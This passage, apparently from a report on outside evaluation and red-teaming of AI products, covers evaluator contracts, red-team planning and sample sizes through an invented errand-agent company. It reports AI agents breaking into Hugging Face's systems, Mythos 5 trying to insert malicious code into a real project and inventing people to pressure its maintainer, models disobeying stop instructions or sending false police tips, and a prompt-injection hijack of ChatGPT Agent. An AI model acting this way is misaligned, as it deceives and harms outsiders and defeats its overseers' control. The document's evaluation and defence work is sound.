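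Metwally argues that terrorism expertise is unusually hard to verify. No recognised body certifies it. Of 1,796 people who spoke at terrorism conferences between 1972 and 2001, 84% spoke only once. Experts move between governments, think tanks and companies, recommend one another, and come to share assumptions. In a study of the 100 terrorism experts the press quoted most, Miller and Mills classed 73 as orthodox and only one as critical of the field and of Western foreign policy.

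Some experts also profit from alarm. SITE Intelligence Group sells access to its collection of extremist material, and it supplied most of the new links when an industry body ran a trial of sharing links to such material between platforms. A mistake in a shared collection can spread to every platform that uses it, and may silence journalists or people documenting war crimes.

His evidence that experts changed the rules is weaker. He was on the losing side at YouTube, and his account of why he lost is his own. He also examined the published minutes of Facebook's policy meetings. Before one meeting in January 2019, staff consulted nine experts on how to designate terrorists, and then recommended designating only people or groups that had been charged or convicted on terrorism grounds. One would expect a broader standard from experts who exaggerate threats. But the minutes give only the experts'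 regions and types of employer, so outsiders can't tell who argued for what, and this lack of accountability is the stronger part of his case.

Metwally cites Fishman as one example, and sees his West Point background as bringing the orthodox view into Facebook. Fishman was also good at explaining terrorism to engineers, and experts who explain things well may spread their assumptions more effectively.

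Metwally does not want companies to stop using experts. He first proposes that whenever they want outside advice, they publish a call for proposals that says what the advice is for, instead of asking friends of friends. This would suit most misuse work, because a company can state its question without describing the weakness that prompted it.

Metwally also wants companies to name their advisers. A former colleague told him people stop cooperating when they learn their names will be public. He accepts anonymity where an adviser's safety is at risk, but not where she is only protecting her reputation, because anonymity may make her less careful. Weapons specialists and people who investigate violent offenders often do face a risk to their safety. A company could give their names to its board and an outside reviewer, and publish only their fields, past employers and financial interests.

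His third proposal is to include critics of the field and people from neglected disciplines, such as anthropology and peace studies. He also suggests a body to certify terrorism experts. This looks like a mistake, because the well-connected experts he complains about are the most likely to run it and could use it to keep the critics out.

The company with the errand agent could apply the first and third proposals before it makes its investigator's post permanent. It would publish the question about theft by carers and invite answers from banks, social services and carers' organisations. It would then pay two or three applicants to spend a day on the same invented case. The bank's investigator would probably notice how a thief could use the agent to avoid a suspicious clerk. Someone who works with carers might notice that the proposed safeguard would also lock out an honest daughter trying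 to pay her mother's heating bill.

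## Setting terms for access, publication and pay

The company with the errand agent wants an outside evaluator to check whether it keeps its promise to investigate every report of theft by a carer within two days. Before she arrives, the two sides should agree in writing which files she may open, whom she may question and what she may publish. Once she has found something embarrassing, the company will be tempted to read vague clauses in its own favour.

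Until autumn 2026, there were few agreements of this kind to copy. In July, OpenAI's AI agents went out of control and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI laboratories, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge of independent evaluation. By mid-November, they had announced seven arrangements.

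### Who got what access

The table draws on a Reuters report, carried by CNA, about Anthropic's evaluators; *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express; and accounts of OpenAI's terms by thezvi and Mother Jones.

| Company and evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Faculty, part of Accenture | Tests of models, including red teaming | More limited than METR's; details unsettled in October | Unsettled in October; Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators |
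| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | No approval needed; Anthropic may make narrow redactions |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | A narrow investigation, the first of three tiers | Anthropic must approve |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
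| OpenAI: METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Samples of saved models and records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results; pre-approved staff | Findings, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Training runs, studied through the models' inner workings | "Deep access", which nobody has defined | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

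METR, which studies whether developers are losing control of their models, had the deepest access. SecureBio, the only biosecurity specialist among the six organisations, had the narrowest. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access once it had finished its review, so the gap at Anthropic may have narrowed since October. OpenAI's agreements of 16 November widened the gap across the industry. As ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes them, all four concern how models behave or OpenAI's ability to notice that behaviour, and none concerns people who misuse models.

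This is understandable after the Hugging Face break-in, in which the models themselves were the problem. Governments also test for biological misuse, and in 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI access to its biological safeguards that was in some ways deeper than anything in the table. But a company that wants to learn about fraud or theft by carers can't use METR's contract unchanged, because some terms that suit evaluations of misalignment would keep an evaluator of misuse from doing the work.

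### Scope

Companies and evaluators have already disagreed about scope. METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment at OpenAI, and OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the agreed assessment was less expansive. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, and can set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, depends on both sides agreeing on its scope.

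A narrow scope can exclude the most important question. After the Hugging Face break-in, Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated on OpenAI's premises. They reconstructed the agents' messages to one another from roughly 1,300 transcripts, but the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training.

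The errand company could make the same mistake by asking its evaluator whether staff open a case within two days of each report, because an automatic e-mail might count as opening a case. The scope should instead cover what happens to a report of theft by a carer from the moment somebody tries to make it. It should include people who gave up on the complaint form, and victims whose carer reads their e-mail and deletes the company's reply. The evaluator should also have perhaps a fifth of her time for anything she finds that the contract doesn't cover.

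### Systems and documents

METR's six staff at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The lack of customer data probably doesn't hinder METR much, since it mainly wants to know what the models do and how Anthropic manages them. The same restriction would leave an evaluator who checks complaints of theft by carers with almost nothing to check.

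The company still has a good reason to protect customer data. The complaints contain bank details, medical letters and accusations against named people, and an elderly customer who asked for help did not agree to let a stranger read their complaint. A workable clause would let the evaluator choose cases from a complete numbered list. Staff would remove names and account numbers from those cases, and she would then read them on a company computer that blocked copying. She should also see a few originals, with the customers' permission, to check that staff had not also removed details that were awkward for the company.

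The evaluator also needs to know that the list of records is complete. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. A contract can require the company to list its relevant records at the start and supply them by a fixed date.

METR wants investigators of incidents caused by AI agents to be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A misuse evaluator could adapt the first request by asking for test accounts. She could then act as the dishonest carer, report herself from another account, and time the company's response. Only one or two managers should know which accounts are hers.

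### Talking to staff

Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. OpenAI's terms are stricter. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee not on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that no standards exist yet for such work.

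An employee who knows about a problem may well not be on the list, and she may not want her employer to know that she has been in touch. OpenAI had also just dismissed three safety researchers, which probably made such conversations harder.

Apollo also agreed not to publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. The clause is defensible because an employee may be mistaken, and a casual remark can look like an official admission in a report. But a company can also use such a clause to block publication of true testimony that no document corroborates.

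The errand company should let its evaluator interview anyone in private, including the contractors who answer the phone. She could publish what they tell her as anonymous testimony, with the company's reply beside it. If three night-shift workers separately tell her that they close complaints unread when the queue gets too long, readers should hear about it even if no manager wrote the practice down.

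### Publication and redaction

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed by 8 October.

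The companies have serious reasons to want some control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies also feared evaluators might carry secrets to competitors. Thieves also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

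A commercial secret may also be evidence of a risk. One contract that Reuters saw could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" means anything the company has not made public, the restriction covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. METR's October agreement with Anthropic is much better on this point. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can redact only narrow categories of information, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

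METR had just worked at Anthropic under a broader redaction clause, which let the company redact any non-public information. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that this study was separate from the embedded programme, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

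McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up too, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. He may be right about the details, and METR still published an uncomfortable conclusion and added that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. But readers have to take the reasons largely on trust, so an evaluator's independence matters even more when a contract allows heavy redaction.

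A contract for misuse work needs its own list of things to redact. The list should include customers' identities and instructions for getting past a safeguard that the company has not yet repaired, but not the number of complaints that waited more than two days. If the two sides disagree about a passage, they could show it to a third person whom both chose beforehand. Each redaction should leave a visible gap labeled with its category, so that readers can ask, for example, why the company removed six passages as "trade secrets" from a report about customer complaints.

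SecureBio's terms are harder to defend. Anthropic has good reason to check a report on biological weapons for dangerous details, but a right to redact those details would be enough. A right to approve the whole report also lets it withhold criticism of its safeguards that poses no danger. Anthropic describes such approval as suitable for new evaluators who are still learning how its models work, but SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report.

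### Testing without sharing secrets

Some of these disputes have a technical solution. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance that an audit can give. This framework was the founding document of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which argues that credible audits depend on deep but secure access to private information. In the summer of 2026, AVERI tried one way to provide this access, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes.

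AVERI wanted to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, with safety questions that Google had never seen. If AVERI sent the questions in the usual way, Google could train later models to answer them, but if Google handed over the model's weights, someone might steal them. The two sides therefore used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. They first approved the code that would run there. The encrypted questions and model went in only after the hardware produced a proof that the enclave was running exactly that code. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, which it then graded.

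In the pilot, AVERI had to accept some Google code that it could not inspect, because that code proved too hard to replace with public code. AVERI also still had to trust Google to some extent, because Google's own services signed and checked the proof. The computing overhead was less than 5%, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. AVERI gave Google its results in confidence, and the partners published the method without a safety score.

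An enclave would suit a weapons specialist well, because she could test a model with questions she must not show its engineers. The errand company could use the same idea for its complaints. Both sides would approve a small program that reads the whole database and reports how many cases staff opened within two days, and no outsider would see a customer's letter. The count would not show whether anybody had investigated those cases properly, so the evaluator would still have to read some of them.

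### Payment and other business

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced Faculty as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic was paying for an arrangement that it said should work differently.

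More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published the same day. They asked AI companies to use evaluators who control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. At a minimum, they said, companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. They also wanted several evaluators with different expertise in each company, freedom for those evaluators to report disagreements with one another, and openness about methods, access and terms. By mid-October the letter had more than 200 signatures.

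Accenture seems to fail the test about other business. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. Accenture therefore makes money by helping other companies adopt the models that Faculty will evaluate, and a damning report would hurt that business. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust them, and that independence is critical. That is true, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate.

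METR looks much better by the same tests. It is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies, and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. But critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replied that no AI company or AI company executive funds it.

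This answers a charge about payment, but Sacks was complaining about ties. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a more detailed version of that complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum's independence rules. He argues that they overlook recent jobs at the company, past consulting, pending job offers, and donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator who has given his shares in a company to his sister and, while evaluating the company, is offered a job there at four times his salary.

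METR also uses large numbers of free tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for their models. It uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR was promised about $71 million in donations in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably pay for many of its own tokens. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model, and some people worry more about its dependence on AI companies for that access than about the free tokens. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the report by Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk, commented that future access depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill.

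The evaluators largely concede the point. METR and Redwood stood by their findings but said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that it had challenged relatively few redactions because it needed good relations with companies. METR deserves credit for these admissions, which show that an evaluator can refuse a company's money and still have a reason to be lenient.

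The simplest clause for the errand company would bar the evaluator and her employer from selling the company anything else during the evaluation and for two years afterwards. Neither side could discuss a job with the other during that time. She would list her shareholdings, and so would any donor who pays a large part of her salary. OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed a further restriction that would stop evaluators placed in one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This makes sense for an individual, but applying it to a whole organisation would prevent the comparisons between companies that make a specialist evaluator worth having.

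### What happened in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay evaluators comes from audits of factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting factories each had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help.

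A two-year study of 473 factories picked 233 at random for new audit rules. Auditors were randomly assigned to these factories and received a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine specks of soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. In response, factories cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the worst polluters making most of the cuts. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully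 under the new one, so the improvement was not just due to finding honest people.

Factories could no longer choose a lenient auditor once auditors were randomly assigned, or threaten to withhold the fee once it was paid centrally. But the researchers changed several things together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from either change. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much, because they gave auditors a reason to fear being caught.

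Evaluating AI companies differs from auditing pollution in ways that weaken the comparison. An emission has a correct measurement that a second team can repeat, but two experts may honestly disagree about whether a model would help a terrorist. Gujarat also had many interchangeable auditors, whereas few people understand both AI and biological weapons. Randomly assigning an expert from a list of three gives little protection, particularly if all three hope to work for the company one day.

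Paying assessors from a central fund is easier to copy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay assessors. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has suggested a rule that companies may pay assessors but not choose them. AVERI took no payment for its Google test, though it accepts free use of AI companies' models. OpenAI chose its four assessors and in many cases approves the individual members of their teams. It may need to vet people who will handle its secrets, but it could explain each rejection to someone outside the company.

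The errand company can imitate much of the Gujarat system cheaply, since its promise about complaints is fairly factual. It could pay a year's fee in advance to a carers' charity or a consumer body, which would choose the evaluator. A second person would then review a random tenth of the files the evaluator had read and compare conclusions.

### Length of stay, and the comparison with banks

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce will have six weeks. Short visits like these can mislead evaluators, because first impressions of a complicated company are often wrong. METR said its view of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times during its eleven weeks of work there, so an evaluator who had left after three weeks might have confidently published the wrong answer.

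Longer stays have the opposite danger. Anthropic has compared METR's position to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Like METR, these examiners read internal papers and can ask the writers to explain them. But a bank can't choose or remove its examiners, and their agency can order it to change its conduct. METR is in Anthropic's offices by invitation and can't order it to change anything. METR's one advantage is that it can publish, whereas US regulators keep most of their examiners' findings confidential.

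Legal powers did not stop bank examiners from growing close to the banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its failures before the financial crisis. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described supervisors who deferred to bankers and were afraid to speak up. One supervisor told Beim he saw "capture" set in within three weeks of starting the job.

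The New York Fed then hired more outspoken examiners, including Carmen Segarra, whom it placed at Goldman Sachs in 2011. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding. They fired her after seven months. The New York Fed denied firing her over the finding, and a judge threw out her lawsuit. She had secretly recorded her colleagues. In excerpts that ProPublica and *This American Life* released in 2014, examiners were reluctant to press Goldman about a deal that one of them called "legal but shady".

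Relying on money from a supervised bank was also a problem. A 2011 US Senate inquiry found that the Office of Thrift Supervision got 12% to 15% of its revenue from one bank, Washington Mutual. The agency's examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there from 2004 to 2008, but the agency did not force the bank to correct its lending. The bank collapsed in 2008.

Bank examiners can do good even when they are too polite. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared similar American banks that received different amounts of attention from supervisors. Those that received more had less risky loans and were no less profitable. METR's team may also do good, but the comparison with banks is less flattering to Anthropic than it sounds, because METR faces the same social pressures as bank examiners without their legal protection.

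Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that bank examiners at least rotate, and he doubts that six people are enough. The errand company could replace its evaluator every two years, with a month's overlap so that her successor can learn where the files are. Someone who works outside the company's offices and doesn't socialize with its staff should recheck her work.

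### Ending the agreement

A company can put pressure on an evaluator by leaving the next contract undecided. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second, broader assessment in early 2027. METR's second assessment at OpenAI has no agreed scope yet, and SecureBio was waiting to hear whether Anthropic would widen its access. All three evaluators therefore have something to lose while they write their first reports. The companies may not intend this pressure, and starting small with a new partner is reasonable. They could still remove most of the pressure by deciding on the next stage before they see the findings, or by letting an outside body decide.

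For its report on February and March 2026, METR offered participants a "silent exit", which let a company withdraw without publicity. This probably helped persuade cautious companies to join a pilot. It would be a mistake in a permanent arrangement, because a company could wait to see what the evaluator found and withdraw before anyone outside knew she had been there.

The errand company should announce the evaluation and its closing date when the work begins. If the company ends the work early, it should pay the full fee and let the evaluator publish her findings so far and the date her login stopped working. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise to describe openly the scope, access and limitations of its work at Anthropic. An evaluator should insist on the right to do the same when a company cuts her work short.

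## Running an assessment and repairing what it finds

The company with the errand agent has an investigator on staff and knows what terms it will offer outsiders. It now wants to find out whether a dishonest carer could use the agent to steal, so it hires two outside testers to work with the investigator. One knows how AI agents fail, and the other was a social worker for elderly people.

### Before there is anything to attack

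The advisers can start while the agent is still a plan. They work with the engineers to act out a theft, taking one planned function at a time. An engineer plays the agent and may do only what the plan allows. When the social worker, playing the carer, asks the agent to telephone the bank, the group soon sees that the clerk would hear a polite caller who knows all the right answers, while the customer would hear nothing about the call.

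The engineers change the plan so that every customer names a trusted contact, who gets a monthly summary of what the agent did with the customer's money. The investigator also asks for a record of who gave each instruction, because without one she could not tell the carer's requests from the customer's. Both changes are easy to make before release. Afterwards, the company would have to ask thousands of existing customers to name a contact, and in many homes the carer would answer the request.

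*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends designs that stay safe even when someone fools the AI model. The errand company could enforce a daily payment limit in its ordinary software, so that persuading the model can't raise it.

The exercise can find flaws in the plan but not in the model, because an engineer who plays the agent will follow the plan and a real model may not. It also gives the company a list of thefts to try once the agent exists.

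### Agreeing what to test

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI runs its external red teams. They want each area of testing to start from a hypothesis: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the errand agent, the risk is theft from a customer who no longer manages her own affairs, by a carer who knows her passwords.

OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know what the model is likely to do well. The outside experts then narrow or widen the list. OpenAI also briefs them on the product, its existing safeguards, and how to record what they find. It lets them choose what to try when it is looking for unknown risks, and gives them fixed scenarios when it wants more structured results. The errand company should probably start by letting testers choose, because those who have spent a week on the company's scenarios will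 find it harder to think of their own.

The company must also decide what counts as a successful attack, one of the questions that *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes settling for each exercise. Here, a tester succeeds if he moves money and neither the customer nor her trusted contact finds out within a month. If the company chooses a standard after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose one that the agent has met.

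Computer-security teams have decades more practice at these preparations. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 69 papers about red teams in cybersecurity and 99 about red teams for AI. None of the AI papers reported a stage in which the team and its host prepared for the attack, and the cybersecurity papers reported no attacks on AI components. A paper may omit preparations that took place, so this doesn't prove that AI red teams skip them, and OpenAI's method clearly includes them.

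Before an assessment, security teams write rules of engagement that cover the scope, the threat model, what the testers may not do, and the testers' legal protection. Sinha and colleagues recommend that the host let testers publish the weaknesses after a grace period, and that the testers stay within the agreed limits. Ahmad and colleagues raise the concern that early access to a product may give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business, so the errand company could add a rule to address this.

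Sinha and colleagues think AI red teaming should become a branch of cybersecurity. Their opponents reply that this would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Cybersecurity's procedures are worth borrowing for work on misuse, but its usual list of threats is not, because security teams mostly study harm to the organisation that hired them. A carer who robs a customer, for example, may not harm the company. Sinha and colleagues recognise this gap and advise teams to consult specialists, such as psychologists or virologists, about wider harms.

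### Choosing a version

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. The table applies them to the errand agent.

| Version | What testers can learn | What may mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model might do for a thief if nothing stopped it | It is harder to use than the finished model, and may be less able |
| Model with some safeguards, such as refusals | Whether it turns down a thief's requests | The product's other checks are missing |
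| Whole product before release | Whether the safeguards work together | The staff who investigate accounts may not be watching yet |
| Product after release | What a thief would really face | Customers may already have lost money |

The company mainly needs the whole product tested before release, because the theft depends on the phone calls and the trusted contact as much as on the model. Testing an unprotected version is still useful for comparison. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers a range of models, from unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to each added safeguard, which is quicker than starting with every safeguard in place.

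Testers also need a suitable way to reach the product. The social worker should use the same app a carer would use. The AI specialist should have a direct connection that lets him send thousands of requests.

### Keeping the test from doing harm

A test can hurt people who have nothing to do with it. In July 2026, UK AISI was measuring how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks, partly to learn how much they would help a criminal. The institute asked AI agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It switched off the developers' cyber filters and gave the agents access to the real internet, because a human attacker would have it too.

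UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the institute ran the task 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real harm.

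Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so this was misalignment during a test for misuse. Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, which UK AISI had used in only 43 runs, so that model went beyond its task about one time in five. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, but it sometimes behaved the same way when the instructions were correct.

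UK AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, but later evidence suggests that a clearer instruction may not prevent such attacks. When UK AISI replayed the incident and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often (The Indian Express, *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, 2026). Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the record, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, 2026). Newer models are not necessarily safer. In September, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made similar attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

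Telling a model that its target is real doesn't quite forbid the attack, but models have ignored direct orders as well. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* describes a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before submitting it. In another run, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information. The errand agent will regularly fill in forms, so its makers should take these minor cases seriously.

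Other developers had similar accidents in 2026. Anthropic found four incidents in tests that one outside partner had built. In the partner's system, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a setup error gave it access. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents' common failure was a lack of monitoring. At UK AISI, the agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but a general security alert didn't catch it until the 28th. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

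Monitoring limits the damage but leaves people outside the test exposed until someone reacts, so a tester should also restrict what the agent can reach. UK AISI now does both, after pausing its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and revising its test designs.

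The errand company can build a pretend bank whose phone numbers ring only in the company's office, and it can block every other call and website. An engineer watches each run and can stop it. The investigator plays the bank clerk, which she can do convincingly, but the company won't learn whether ordinary clerks would be suspicious. To find out, it would have to ask a real bank to take part in a later test.

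### How many attempts are enough

An AI model may answer the same request differently each time, so a tester who tries a theft once and fails has learned little. If the model helps a thief once in every 200 attempts on average, a tester who makes 200 attempts will still miss the failure more than a third of the time.

To see why, write *p* for the chance that one attempt exposes the failure, here 1/200 or 0.005. The chance that an attempt misses it is 1 − *p*, or 0.995. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all miss is 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* times:

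chance of missing every time = (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 200 attempts this is about 0.37, so the testers have only a 63% chance of seeing the failure. For a 95% chance, they need to bring the chance of missing it down to 0.05. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) ≈ 597.6

which means 598 attempts. A handy approximation is to divide three by *p*, which gives 600.

The company can use the same calculation to judge how far to trust a clean result. If 598 attempts reveal nothing, the true failure rate is probably below 1 in 200. But at a rate of 1 in 200, there would still be 50 failures a day if customers' carers made 10,000 requests of this kind daily.

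The formula assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Testers can accidentally break this assumption by sending 598 slightly different wordings of one cover story, which tests that story thoroughly but leaves other cover stories untested.

A real attacker's attempts aren't independent, because he learns from each one. Suppose a carer could tell the agent 200 different cover stories, and exactly one of them always works. Testers who pick a story at random each time have a 1-in-200 chance per attempt, so they still need 598 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it. A thieving carer who never repeats a failed story has a 1-in-200 chance only on his first attempt. He will find the right story after about 100 attempts on average, and 200 at most. From then on he succeeds every time, and so does anyone he tells.

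Because the thief has to experiment, the company also has a chance to stop him. A hundred strange requests from one account should attract attention, so the testers should record both how often they succeed and how many alarms they set off before succeeding.

NIST describes an example of an attacker's advantage from tests in which hostile instructions hidden in a document or website take control of an AI agent. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, resisted existing attacks much better than its predecessor. When CAISI's staff wrote new attacks for it, the success rate rose sharply. The company should therefore spend part of its budget on random attempts, which are cheap and can run overnight, and part on people who study the agent and adapt their attacks to it.

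### Two flaws that looked harmless

In July 2025, CAISI's team found two weaknesses in the conventional software of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on its user's behalf. Random attempts, however many, would probably not have revealed what the team found. The team at first thought that the product's other protections made both weaknesses useless to an attacker.

The team included people who knew conventional computer security and people who knew how to attack AI agents. After more analysis, they found they could get past those protections by combining the two weaknesses with a way of hijacking the agent. The complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI acknowledged that, in some circumstances, the attack would have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the problem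 immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

The attack was easy to observe once somebody had put it together. At a success rate of one half, five independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. It was harder to suspect that the two weaknesses could be combined, and a team made up only of security specialists might well have classified both as harmless. This is a good reason for the errand company's social worker and AI specialist to work in the same room rather than send in separate reports.

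### Recording and rating

OpenAI asks its testers to record each finding in a set format, with the exact request, the model's answer, the type of harm, a risk level, and the reasons for that level. The errand company should add the agent's version and the number of failed attempts, which testers tend to forget once an attempt succeeds. It should also restrict access to the records, because they contain working attacks.

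The social worker soon finds a serious flaw without using any cleverly worded prompts. Carers often set up the account for the person they look after, so she does the same. When the agent asks for a trusted contact, she enters a friend's name. In a real theft, that friend could be an accomplice, and every monthly summary would go to them.

The engineers rate this as minor because nothing has malfunctioned. The investigator rates it as severe because it disables the only check that would have revealed the theft, and any carer could do it. The company should have both sides write down their ratings before they discuss them. Otherwise, the engineers might persuade her, or she might keep quiet.

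A rating is useful only if it leads to action. VentureBeat reports that members of OpenAI's network submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI needed some way to sort the attacks, and delaying a product over every oddity would be unreasonable. But OpenAI set the thresholds itself, and Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming needs thresholds that someone outside the company has specified.

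The company should keep the findings that fall below its threshold and reread them together, since the two weaknesses CAISI found would both have fallen below it at first. Ahmad and colleagues expect rating to get harder as models improve, because testers will need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

### Repairing and testing again

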